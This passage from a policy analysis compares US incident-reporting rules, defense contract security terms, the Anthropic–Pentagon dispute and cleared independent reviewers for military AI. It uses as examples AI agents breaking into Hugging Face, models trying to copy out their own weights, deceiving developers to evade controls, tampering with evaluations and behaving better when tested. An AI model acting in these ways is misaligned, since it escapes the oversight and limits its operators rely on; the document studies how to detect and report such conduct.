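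The deadline is harder to determine. The break-in was an unauthorized autonomous action, one of the concerning behaviors that OpenAI would have at most 7 days to report. But the bill's definition of weight theft includes a model's attempt to gain unauthorized access to systems containing model weights, and Hugging Face stores the weights of many models. Read literally, that definition gives OpenAI only 72 hours. The company could argue that the provision is meant to protect a contractor's own weights. Interference with an evaluation pipeline also has a 72-hour limit, so if the agents had tampered with their own test, the shorter deadline would apply however weight theft is defined.

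| Who learns of the break-in | 72-hour rule | 7-day rule |
|---|---|---|
| Under secretary for research and engineering | By day 3 | By day 7 |
| Armed services committees | By day 10 | By day 14 |
| NSA's AI security center and Cyber Command | After the secretary forwards the report; no deadline | After the secretary forwards the report; no deadline |
| Hugging Face | No duty to tell it | No duty to tell it |
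| The public | No duty to tell it | No duty to tell it |

The report would have identified the model, the suspected method of attack and the steps OpenAI had taken to contain the attack. The bill sets no deadline for passing the report to the NSA and Cyber Command, the offices best equipped to judge whether the same agents could get into military networks. It also has no provision for warning the victim. OpenAI might well have warned Hugging Face anyway, but if Hugging Face hadn't learned how the agents got in, it would have had difficulty preventing another intrusion.

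Under the committee's section 1634, reporting would depend largely on how a company interpreted the word "acute". If OpenAI's contracts were large enough and the company judged the break-in to be an acute national-security risk, the secretary would have heard within 72 hours and the committees within another 7 days. A company under pressure might decide that an attack on a website for sharing models was embarrassing but not an acute risk.

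Section 1501 would probably not have required a report, because the Department was not using, testing or developing the agents. If the Department was using a closely related model, that model's tendency to escape could have counted as a covered vulnerability, and someone at OpenAI could have reported it through the protected channel. The Department would then have learned of it, though it is unclear when, and Congress might have seen it as part of a trend in the next annual report. The Senate repository would have received nothing, because the agents were not part of a lethal weapon or a targeting system.

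### A fault in the Department's own copy

The results differ for a model that the Department fine-tunes and runs itself, like the copy in the earlier example that 60 analysts use to recommend targets. In this case, one analyst notices that when a database is offline, the model fills in old locations and presents them as current.

The analyst could report the fault through the protected channel in section 1501, and it would qualify as an incident or at least a near miss. The official in charge could order new tests, restrict the model or warn other units. But because there are only 60 users, the official might reasonably treat the fault as a program-level matter, and the bill would then not require anyone to confirm a fix before the analysts resumed using the model. The armed services committees would probably see the case only as a number in the annual report.

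The Gillibrand clause would do little, because the company that made the original model can't see what happens on the Department's network. But another part of section 5 requires the secretary to notify the committees within 7 days of "the discovery of a covered incident by the Department", and the definition of an incident is not limited to models that a company runs. The invented locations might count as deception, though it is safer to class them as behavior that poses a significant risk to the Department's operations.

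It is unclear when an analyst's discovery counts as the Department's. The bill doesn't require the analyst to tell the secretary. It does require a procedure for raising anomalous outputs in high-consequence uses such as targeting, but a fault in an ordinary planning tool might never be reported to the secretary. The Department could also delay reporting by putting off being told about a problem. The committee's section 1634 is weaker here because, although it requires notice of incidents that the Department discovers itself, it counts the 7 days from the receipt of a company's notification, and in these cases there would be no such notification.

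The repository would probably cover the fault, since the model helps validate targets. If logistics staff used the same copy to locate fuel depots, the section would not cover the fault.

None of the designs requires the Department to report faults to the company that made the original model, so a fault that did not come from the fine-tuning could stay in the commercial product. The designs also do not require agencies outside the Department, such as the Central Intelligence Agency, to report faults in their own copies.

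The House program and a contract clause therefore complement each other, since the program can collect fault reports from the Department's own staff and the clause can cover faults found in a company's laboratory. Negotiators could include both in the final act without much conflict, preferably with fixed deadlines for the House program and a duty to warn the original developer when secrecy allows.

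### Comparison with California's deadlines

California's SB 53 usually allows 15 days to report an incident, while the shorter of the Gillibrand bill's deadlines is three days. They differ even more in which events must be reported, because most of SB 53's categories require actual harm, whereas the Gillibrand bill covers attempts, weaknesses and new abilities.

| Event | SB 53 | Gillibrand bill |
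|---|---|---|
| Someone steals weights and nobody is hurt | No report | 72 hours |
| A model tries to copy out its own weights and fails | No report, unless it also deceived its developer and raised catastrophic risk | 72 hours |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this | 15 days, if catastrophic risk is materially higher | 7 days |
| A developer finds a new ability related to biological weapons | Not an incident in itself | 7 days |
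| An incident puts someone at imminent risk of death | 24 hours | Still 72 hours or 7 days |

California's law is stricter in the last case because the Gillibrand bill has no emergency deadline. A company could lawfully take a week to report a dangerous malfunction that did not involve theft or tampering. A 24-hour rule would be easy to add, and it is at least as necessary for a model connected to weapons or military networks as for a chatbot. California also protects some employees of frontier developers who disclose a catastrophic danger, while section 5 of the Gillibrand bill protects the information in a report but not the employee who discovered the problem.

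Both systems would apply to a company that sells to both markets, because the Gillibrand bill leaves other reporting duties in place. But if a term of the defense contract overrode SB 53, the Department would receive a report that California did not.

### Whether broad definitions discourage sharing

Wiley Rein raises the main objection from contractors. It calls the definitions in section 1501 "incredibly broad" and points out that they extend beyond cyber incidents to "harms" that the bill does not define. A company may hesitate to show the government an unfinished model if the model becomes subject to broad reporting. That would be a real loss, because early access lets the Department find problems while they are still easy to fix, and an unfinished model naturally has more weaknesses than a finished one.

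The number of reports could also make serious incidents easy to miss. If 100,000 people each made ten requests a day, and one answer in 10,000 went outside approved limits, the Department would have 100 covered incidents a day, or 36,500 a year, most of them trivial. The official could group reports about the same fault, but the bill sets no minimum level of seriousness for this category.

Supporters can reply that the House program would emphasize "non-punitive reporting" and protect sensitive and proprietary information. Aviation has shown that this kind of reporting can work. Pilots and air traffic controllers in the United States send confidential reports of mistakes and near misses to NASA, which removes their names. The Federal Aviation Administration generally does not use the reports to punish the people who file them, except in cases such as accidents and crimes. The Senate bill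 would require the secretary to follow aviation models where practicable, but neither chamber's bill would send the reports to an outside body like NASA.

Section 1501 offers weaker protection than this comparison suggests. The Department could not penalize someone "on the basis of that report alone", but it could still act on the fault that the report revealed. Wiley Rein notes that this may protect contractors less than they hope. Some of this weakness is unavoidable, since the Department must be able to stop using a dangerous model no matter who reported it. But a company could reasonably fear that a candid report would hurt its chances of winning the next contract.

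The section also bars only retaliation by the Department, so it would not protect an engineer from retaliation by an employer for reporting a flaw in the employer's model. An existing law protects employees of defense contractors who disclose legal violations or substantial dangers to public safety, but a worrying weakness in an unfinished model might be neither. Confidentiality is also limited, since a report under the Gillibrand bill would go to at least seven offices.

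The objection is fairly strong against section 1501 and weaker against the contract clause. Under the House text, a model probably becomes reportable when it enters the Department's testing or procurement, so a company can avoid reporting by withholding it. Under the Gillibrand bill, the duty applies whether or not the company has shared the model, so a company gains nothing by withholding it. The clause also covers only matters that a responsible developer would want to escalate anyway, such as stolen weights or a model that evades its controls, although "material vulnerability" could be read very broadly without good guidance.

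Section 1501 would be better if it separated compulsory reports from voluntary ones. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries and treats mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels as separate parts of a system's design. It also distinguishes systems run by regulators from those run by agencies without regulatory powers. The House text combines these functions in one program, under an official who would both promise not to punish and recommend restrictions. Congress could require reports of theft, loss of control and serious harm by a fixed deadline, and direct reports of near misses and weaknesses in unfinished models to a confidential channel outside the offices that award contracts.

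## Security and safety terms in defense contracts

Congress can also impose duties on AI companies through defense contracts, since a company that wants the Department of Defense's business has to accept the contract's terms. The Gillibrand bill's incident-reporting clause would work this way. Section 1513 of the defense act for 2026, which is already in force, directs the Department to write security requirements for its AI suppliers. Suppliers can also write terms into these contracts. In 2026 Anthropic tried to keep two limits on military use in its contract, and the dispute reached two federal courts.

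### From statute to penalty

A purchasing statute usually sets a goal and leaves the Department to write the details. The Department then amends the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), its addition to the government's purchasing rules, normally after publishing a draft for comment. The amendment contains standard clauses that contracting officers put into new contracts. A clause can require the company to impose the same terms on its subcontractors.

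Someone then has to check whether the company complies. If it doesn't comply, the Department can withhold payment, end the contract or bar the company from future ones. A company that knowingly misstates its compliance may also owe three times the government's loss under the False Claims Act.

For example, a clause might require two employees to approve every copy of a model's weights. An assessor would compare the access logs with the approvals. If the company had certified compliance while engineers were copying weights without both approvals, it could lose the contract and face a fraud suit.

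How well these terms work depends heavily on who checks compliance. The defense contractor MORSECORP rated its own cybersecurity at 104 on a scale that runs from −203 to 110. An outside consultant later put the score at −142, and the company took almost a year to correct its figure. It paid $4.6 million in 2025 to settle the government's claims, but only after the Department had relied on the wrong score for more than two years.

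### What section 1513 requires

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) orders the secretary of defense to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for AI. The framework must cover:

- insider threats and the training of the Department's workforce;
- supply-chain risks, such as counterfeit parts and poisoned training data;
- tampering by adversaries;
- theft or accidental exposure of AI systems and data;
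- the management of security, including continuous monitoring and incident reporting.

The secretary must give priority to the most capable systems, which attackers are likely to want most. At the strictest level, contractors would have to protect these systems to a standard similar to the one for national security systems, the government's networks for intelligence and military command. That is a much higher standard than SB 53's, which lets each company choose its own practices.

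Section 1513 covers security and barely addresses how a model behaves. It doesn't require suppliers to test whether a model deceives its operators, and a model that is secure against theft may still recommend the wrong target. Of the four duties in SB 53, the section covers one thoroughly and addresses incident reporting briefly.

The requirements apply to any entity with a contract "or other agreement" with the Department under which it develops, deploys, stores or hosts AI that the Department has acquired. They have no threshold for revenue or computing power, so a cloud company that only stores the weights is covered. A laboratory that sold the Department a fine-tuned model would probably also have to protect the original model, because the definition includes the code, data and parameters behind the system.

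The rules have two likely gaps. A laboratory that supplies its model only through another firm has no agreement with the Department, so the rules would bind it only if the other firm's contract passed them down. The Department also buys many prototypes through "other transactions", flexible agreements that the DFARS generally does not cover. Anthropic's 2025 agreement with the Department, worth up to $200 million, was one of these. Section 1513 allows the Department to amend the DFARS "or take other similar action", and the Department would have to use the second option to cover these agreements.

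| Step | What section 1513 provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | A framework for listed threats, strictest for the most capable systems | When the framework must be finished |
| Regulation | An amendment of the DFARS or similar action | The form and the date |
| Contract clause | Duties for those who develop, deploy, store or host AI | The wording, and whether subcontractors are bound |
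| Audit | Monitoring as a topic of the framework | Who checks, and how often |
| Penalty | Nothing specific | Left to ordinary contract remedies and fraud law |

The secretary must also weigh the security benefits of each requirement against the drawbacks of slowing AI development and deployment, but Congress gave no formula for doing so. Basumallik and colleagues contrast the provision with the January strategy memo, which ranks delay as the greater risk, and suggest that Congress may have to be "dogged" in checking that the Department takes the security benefits seriously. An official who accepts the memo's ranking could justify very light rules for most systems. It would be harder to justify omitting the strictest level this way, because the secretary "shall ensure" that it exists, but the secretary also decides which systems belong in it.

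The section's only fixed date was June 16, 2026, when the Department's progress update to the congressional defense committees was due. Basumallik and colleagues, writing in July, do not report whether the committees received it. The Department did not have to publish the update, so the lack of public information is weak evidence of whether it complied.

Section 1513 tells the Department to build, where feasible, on the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, the program that checks whether defense contractors meet cybersecurity rules. Ferraro, Growley and colleagues (2026), lawyers who advise contractors, expect the framework to enter both that program and the DFARS. On July 13, 2026, the Department's chief information officer suspended the program's move to its second phase, which would have made assessments by outside firms much more common. Purchasing offices may still ask for self-assessments,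 and the underlying rules still apply. But unless the Department adds a separate check, AI suppliers may largely end up assessing their own compliance.

### Why some compliance rules become paperwork

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, examines seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It identifies four elements that successful regimes need: capable leadership with enough resources, clear security requirements, a way to verify compliance, and enforcement. Regimes weak in any one of these had less compliance and more gaps in security.

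Section 1513 is fairly strong on requirements, but it names no auditor and no penalty, and it tells the secretary to identify funding without providing any. A supplier could write a policy on insider threats, have an executive certify that the company follows it, and never face an inspector. Mitch and colleagues suggest that an AI program based on federal purchasing include regular vulnerability scans, third-party audits, and the power to suspend or revoke a developer's authorization. The Department could include all of these without a new law.

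Even a well-run purchasing program reaches only companies that want federal business, and very strict terms could drive some of them away. Mitch and colleagues rate this approach as medium for both security and likely compliance, and a mandatory regime for all high-risk developers as high on both. These ratings are judgments, not measured results, but the reasoning is sound, because a laboratory with large commercial sales can afford to turn down a defense contract. The study concerns security, which an auditor can check by inspecting locks and logs, and a promise about how a model will behave is harder to audit.

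### Anthropic's two limits

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) is the best record of what happens when a supplier sets its own terms, and it relies mostly on undisputed facts. American defense and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. Anthropic's policy for military users was looser than its commercial one and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

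These limits were only written terms. Anthropic could not see the Department's prompts, and it could not alter or shut down a model after delivery. The Department seems to have had no security objection to the limits at first. It gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and the $200 million agreement followed in July 2025.

That fall, the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Department platform for generative AI. The Department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a term that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. It also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would offer little protection.

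On February 24, 2026, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said no vendor would hold a veto over the Department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Judge Rita Lin later pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to label Anthropic a danger to national security while also treating it as essential.

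Amodei refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Department six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the same day that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation, dated March 3, was based on a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. On March 4 Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract, saying he thought they were "very close."

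The Department relied on two statutes, so the dispute went to two courts. The first statute lets the secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems if an adversary might sabotage or subvert them. On August 27 Lin ruled that the Department had misused it. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing its views, and had denied the company a fair process. By then the Department had stopped arguing that Anthropic could interfere with deployed models and was warning instead that the company might deliver a poisoned update, but Lin found no evidence for this. Her ruling left the Department free to choose another supplier.

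The challenge under the second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, had the opposite result. On September 25 the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the Department's exclusion of Claude from its supply chain. The opinion, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), links the exclusion to Anthropic's refusal "to relax contractual prohibitions" on the use of Claude. The majority found that the Department had "ample support" for seeing a national-security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

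Critics object to how the D.C. Circuit majority read the statute. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling even though Congress's own words point to different threats. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that more kinds of conduct can now make a contractor a "supply chain risk".

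On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, wrote on November 20 that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that had favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Under the two current rulings, the Department may keep Claude out of its supply chain but may not ban all dealings between its contractors and Anthropic.

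### Supplier terms as a substitute for law

The dispute gives several reasons to doubt that companies' own terms can substitute for legislation while it is pending. Some people hope they can, because a supplier can adopt a limit long before Congress passes one, and Anthropic's limits applied throughout its defense work.

Anthropic had no way to detect a violation, so if an analyst had used Claude for mass surveillance on a classified network, the company would have learned of it only if someone reported it. The Department could also buy from other suppliers, and one supplier's limit does little if a competitor will sell a similar model without it. Hegseth said at the February meeting that many other vendors had never raised such concerns, and eight companies have since agreed to supply AI for lawful operational use on classified networks.

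Refusing was also expensive. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. The California ruling offers some protection against punishment on that scale. But even if Anthropic wins everything it has asked for, the Department can still decline to buy from it, so a supplier can keep a limit in its contract only as long as the Department accepts it.

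A reasonable objection to letting suppliers set these limits is that a vendor creates operational uncertainty when it "reserves control over lawful military uses" of an essential system (Thayer, 2026, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*). The best evidence is Michael's sworn statement that Anthropic's leaders told the Department in December 2025 that the Department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a limit. If that is accurate, it was a poor arrangement, because a commander under attack can't wait for a company to respond. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions.

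A statute could address the same two concerns without giving a company this role. The Gillibrand bill, for example, would require written approval for autonomous weapons and certain analysis of people in the United States. This requirement would be weaker than Anthropic's prohibitions because an official could approve these uses. But it would apply to every supplier's model, so the Department could not avoid it by changing suppliers.

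### The June 2026 memorandum

NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026, makes it harder for suppliers to enforce their own limits. It requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can disable, degrade, or prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on. It also bars anyone from materially modifying such a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

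This rules out the most effective supplier terms, those that the company can enforce technically. Anthropic's limits would not have violated the rule, because the company had no control over deployed models. A filter that a company runs itself to block certain military requests might well violate it. OpenAI has said it keeps full control of its safety systems under its defense contract, and it is unclear how that fits with the memorandum.

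The memorandum also directs the secretary of defense and other agency heads to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies. This includes companies that work only as subcontractors. An agency head may grant exceptions of up to a year and must report each one to two White House advisers within 30 days, but the memorandum does not require a report to Congress. The policies cover reliability and security, so in principle an agency could drop a supplier for careless security as well as for refusing contract terms. The memorandum does not define a "pattern of conduct", which gives agencies a lot of discretion in applying the term.

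Other parts gave the Department and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until October 3, to update their purchasing processes so they could quickly adopt the most advanced models from several vendors. By the same date, officials had to draft a joint strategy with baseline security practices and standard testing methods for AI.

Much of this fits section 1513. The baseline practices could become part of the section's framework, and the ban on unapproved changes is a sensible defense against tampering. Buying from several vendors makes the Department less dependent on any one of them, but it also leaves more companies to audit.

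The two texts can conflict in an emergency. If a company discovers that an attacker has tampered with a deployed model, the safest response may be to switch the model off at once. Under the memorandum, the company may not have the power to do that for a system that troops rely on, so the response depends on how quickly it can reach a government official and how quickly that official acts. This limit is defensible because a sudden shutdown could also kill soldiers. But a contract under section 1513 should therefore name an official whom the company can reach at any hour, which neither text requires.

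Strict security takes time to build and inspect, so it is also in tension with the memorandum's call to adopt new models "without delay". Section 1513 would prevail in a direct conflict because it is a statute and, by the memorandum's own terms, agencies must implement the memorandum consistently with the law. Such a conflict may be rare, because both texts leave the Department enough discretion to comply with both by writing a light framework and buying quickly.

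### Models without a supplier

Contract terms would not apply if the Department trained a frontier model with its own staff on its own computers, because there would be no supplier to bind, audit or penalize.

Section 1513 reflects this limit. Its framework must address the security of the Department's AI systems in general, so it could include advice for models built inside the government. But its binding requirements apply only to outside entities, and only for AI that the Department has "acquired", a word that does not naturally describe a model it made itself. The section does not cover agencies outside the Department, such as the Central Intelligence Agency.

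Contract security terms would only partly cover a fine-tuned copy of a model. For the model that 60 analysts use to recommend targets, the company that trained the original could have to protect the weights it still holds, and a cloud firm that hosted the Department's copy could have to protect that copy. The Department's own engineers, who changed the model's behavior and can copy its weights, would have no contractual duty. If the Department had started from an open-weight model, which anyone can download for free, it might not have a contract with the developer either.

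NSPM-11's requirements cover models that agencies build themselves, but a president can withdraw those requirements. A lasting duty would need a statute that directly binds the secretary or agency head, and someone other than a contracting officer would need to check compliance.

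## Independent reviewers with security clearances

Anyone outside an agency who checks a classified model needs a security clearance. Inspectors general and the staff of congressional committees have clearances, but few of them could test a frontier model. Since 2021, several people and groups have proposed bringing in cleared reviewers who could. Under most of the recent proposals, these reviewers would examine companies' models. The proposals that cover government-held models are older and less detailed.

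### Who would review what

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is an independent agency that reviews counterterrorism programs, including secret ones, for their effect on privacy and civil liberties. In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up, recommended strengthening the board so that it could oversee AI in counterterrorism. Patel and Patrick Toomey, of the American Civil Liberties Union, argued in April 2024 that oversight of national-security AI should be modeled on the board. In July 2024 EPIC urged the board to examine how intelligence agencies develop, buy, deploy and operate AI.

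A board like this could cover government-held models because it reviews agencies' conduct rather than companies' products. The existing board could cover only some of these models because its mandate is counterterrorism. A model that picks targets in a conventional war would mostly fall outside that mandate, so Congress would have to widen the mandate or create a new board to cover it fully.

A memo in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* has a more detailed plan for commercial models. Under the June 2026 executive order, the NSA both helps write the classified cyber benchmarks and decides which models meet them. The memo would give the testing to federally funded research and development centers, nonprofit laboratories that work mainly for the government. It names four, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and a center run by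 MITRE. A developer would volunteer a model, and the Department of Defense would assign it to a center. The center would test it on isolated computers and report a result for each standard: above the threshold, below it or undetermined. The NSA's director would still make the final decision. The plan doesn't cover models that an agency has trained or fine-tuned.

Amodei's November 2026 outline for legislation would place embedded evaluators inside the companies, and an earlier essay proposed giving them "employee-like access". Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators voluntarily. In September, the White House and six AI companies also signed an accord that contains voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). An evaluator with the right clearance might watch a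 company prepare a model for a classified network, but would not be at the agency to observe the model once the agency ran its own copy.

Other proposals would expand the role of existing government bodies. OpenAI's blueprint would have CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI center, test models before release. According to Lawfare, section 6601 of the 2026 defense authorization act requires the NSA's AI Security Center to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft and sabotage. Neither text requires either center to test another agency's models, and neither provides for anyone outside the NSA to test the NSA's.

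A president could immediately order agencies to open their models to cleared reviewers, although the next president could cancel the order just as quickly. In SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* (2026), Collin Hogue-Spears of the security firm Black Duck argues that existing national-security statutes offer no obvious basis for forcing companies to submit models. That limit doesn't apply to a president's orders to agencies.

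### Five choices

The label on a review body tells us little about how independent it is. Five choices matter more:

- **Appointment and removal.** If the head of the reviewed agency can replace the reviewers, they have a reason to be gentle.
- **Access.** A reviewer who can only send a model questions will miss a good deal. To look for a hidden loyalty or a model that behaves better in tests, reviewers would probably need the weights, the training records and logs of real use.
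- **Power.** Reviewers may only give advice, or they may be able to compel an official to answer it, or to block a deployment.
- **Reporting.** A finding that goes only to the program's own managers can stay there.
- **Money.** Whoever pays can cut the budget after an unwelcome report.

Two existing boards show how these choices work out in secret parts of the government.

### The nuclear safety board

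Congress has dealt with a similar exemption before. Commercial nuclear reactors need a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, but most plants that made material for nuclear weapons were exempt, and the Energy Department and its predecessors regulated themselves. In the 1980s the public learned of serious contamination and safety problems at several of these plants. Congress responded in 1988 by creating the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board.

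The president appoints the board's five members, with the Senate's consent, for staggered five-year terms, and no more than three may belong to one party. Congress gives the board its own budget, recently about $40 million a year, which pays for a staff of roughly 100, some of them stationed permanently at weapons sites. The board can hold hearings and issue subpoenas, but it can't shut down a plant or fine anyone. It has no authority over naval reactors.

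Its main power is to make the energy secretary answer. The procedure works like this:

1. The board sends the secretary a draft recommendation and allows 30 days for comments.
2. After the board issues the final version, the secretary has 45 days to accept or reject it, in whole or in part. The board can extend this deadline. Both documents are public unless they contain classified information.
3. If the secretary accepts, the Energy Department has 90 days to write a plan and normally a year to carry it out.
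4. If the secretary rejects a recommendation, the board can reaffirm it. The secretary must then make a final decision and explain any further rejection to Congress.

When the board finds an imminent or severe threat to public health and safety, the president makes the decision.

The Energy Department has accepted most of the board's recommendations. In 2011, for example, the board reported that managers at a waste treatment plant under construction in Hanford, Washington, were discouraging technical dissent about safety. The department accepted the board's recommendation but disputed some of its findings. The department's duty to respond doesn't ensure that it responds well, and some of the problems the board has raised took many years to fix.

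In 2018 the Energy Department issued an order that restricted the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's access to the department's facilities, staff and documents. Congress then strengthened the board's right of access in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2020. A reviewer of military AI should expect similar disputes, probably over logs and model weights, and would need a statutory right of access from the beginning.

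The nuclear timetable is too slow for AI. The basic deadlines allow 165 days (30 + 45 + 90) to produce a plan and another year to carry it out, for a total of 530 days. A company that updates its model four times a year would have released five new versions by then. An AI board with a ten-day deadline could recommend suspending, for example, the model that 60 analysts use to recommend targets, which outputs false locations when a database is offline. The secretary of defense would have to accept or refuse by a fixed date and give the armed services committees a reason. The secretary could refuse and the analysts could keep using the model, but there would be a record of who made that decision and why.

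None of the main 2026 defense AI bills appears to create such a board. This kind of board seems the better model for government-held AI because it was designed for dangerous technology that the government owns and operates in secret.

### The privacy board

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) has a similar formal structure. PCLOB's *History and Mission* describes a bipartisan board of five members, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, of whom only the chair works full time. The board has security clearances and broad access to agency records. It must report to the president and to many congressional committees at least twice a year, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 42, §2000ee*. These reports must mention any proposals that the government adopted against the board's advice.

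The board can't compel an answer, though. To get a subpoena, it has to ask the attorney general, who can refuse. This is awkward when the board is reviewing the FBI, which is part of the attorney general's department. The board must report any refusal to Congress.

Advice alone has sometimes had an effect. PolicyRisk's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* recounts that in 2014 the board concluded that the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records was illegal. Congress ended the program the next year. But Edward Snowden had exposed the program in 2013, so the board was adding a legal analysis to a public scandal. It is much less clear that the same report would have ended a program the public had never heard of, as would normally be the case with a classified model.

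Congress has also sometimes limited the board. Aftergood (2015), in *House Intelligence Bill Would Limit PCLOB Oversight*, reported on a House committee's plan to deny the board access to information about covert action, and a version of that restriction became law that December. The Intercept (2016) described a House bill that would have limited the board's spending to areas Congress specifically authorized. The bill would also have required the board to report its disagreements with intelligence agencies to Congress, even those from informal discussions. Agencies might be less candid with a reviewer who had to report every disagreement.

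The bar on reviewing covert action could leave a large gap in the oversight of AI. If the Central Intelligence Agency used an AI agent in a covert cyber operation, the agency could treat the agent's test results as part of the operation and withhold them from reviewers. A statute could reduce this problem by letting reviewers see how the agent was built, how it performed in tests and whether anyone had lost control of it, without revealing whom the agency used it against.

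The board then stopped working almost entirely. According to CDT's *January U.S. Newsletter*, President Trump threatened on January 22, 2025, to fire the board's Democratic members if they did not resign by the following day. He then did so, leaving one member in office. The board needs three members for a quorum, and without a quorum it can't open new investigations or issue reports as a board. Vacancies had left it without a quorum before.

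When James (2026) wrote *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* in November, the case of two fired members was before an appeals court. Their prospects look poor because the Supreme Court ruled in *Slaughter* in June 2026 that presidents have unlimited authority to fire members of independent agencies, as Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision* describes it. Presidents could probably fire members of the nuclear safety board just as easily, as well as members of a new AI board that Congress designed the same way.

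### Protection against removal

Congress may be able to protect reviewers from being fired, even if it cannot protect the board above them. It gave a separate advisory board the final say over hiring and firing the director of Voice of America, the government's international broadcaster. When officials tried to fire the director without the board's approval, he sued and won. Judge Pillard wrote for the D.C. Circuit in *Abramowitz v. Lake* (November 10, 2026) that giving the board this power is consistent with Article II of the Constitution.

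Congress could copy it by creating a chief AI examiner whom the secretary of defense could not dismiss without a board's consent. Firing the board's members would not get around this, because nobody could then give consent until the president appointed new members and, if the statute required it, the Senate confirmed them. The protection is uncertain, because the Supreme Court could reverse the ruling, and judges may allow the president more control over someone who inspects weapons than over a broadcaster.

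Congress could also put the reviewers in the legislative branch, at its audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The head of GAO serves a 15-year term, and the president can't fire them without Congress. GAO already has cleared staff who audit weapons programs, although it has long had trouble getting information from intelligence agencies. The Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that an official whom Congress can remove may not exercise executive power, so GAO could examine a model and publish or classify its findings, but it could not block the model's use. That limit seems acceptable because the reviewers would be hard to fire.

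A simpler repair would let a board's staff finish inquiries, inspect systems and report to Congress even when the board lacks a quorum. A president could still fire the members, but that would do less to stop the board's work.

### The Department's own committee

Section 1535 of the defense act for 2026 created the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee to prepare the Department of Defense for AI more advanced than any that exists today, including artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. The committee is not an outside reviewer, though its remit includes evaluation, governance, risk mitigation and humans' ability to override AI.

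Everyone required to sit on the steering committee is a senior Defense Department official. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* lists the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs as co-chairs, with the services' vice chiefs, several under secretaries and the chief digital and AI officer among the members. Some of these people approve weapons or deploy AI in their ordinary jobs, and the deputy secretary can waive the reviews in Directive 3000.09. The committee is well placed to make policy because its members can carry out what they agree on, but it is badly placed to judge whether the Department is obeying that policy.

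Basumallik and colleagues point out that the committee also has no dedicated staff or budget and need only meet once every three months, so it might hold just three or four meetings before its report to Congress is due on January 31, 2027. They worry that busy principals will send subordinates who can draft a report but can't settle disagreements. The committee ends on December 31, 2027.

It is not publicly known whether the committee has met. Three months after the April deadline for setting it up, there was no public sign of it, and no newer information appears to be public. The Department has no duty to announce a meeting, so this silence is only weak evidence of inactivity. *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) includes a March letter to Secretary Hegseth about the committee. According to Basumallik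 and colleagues, the senator used the letter to ask for a staff briefing within 60 days. The January report will be the first firm evidence of what the committee has done.

### How the designs compare

The table scores each design as if Congress had extended it to a model that the Department of Defense trains or fine-tunes and runs itself. "Strong" means that the Department would have little control over that part of the review, except for access and power, where it means that the reviewer would have a lot of access or power. The last column shows what each design covers now.

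| Design | Appointment and removal | Access | Power | Reporting | Money | Covers government-held models now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board like the nuclear safety board | Partial: president can probably fire members | Strong | Partial: secretary must answer | Strong: Congress, and the public where possible | Partial: yearly budget from Congress | No such AI board exists |
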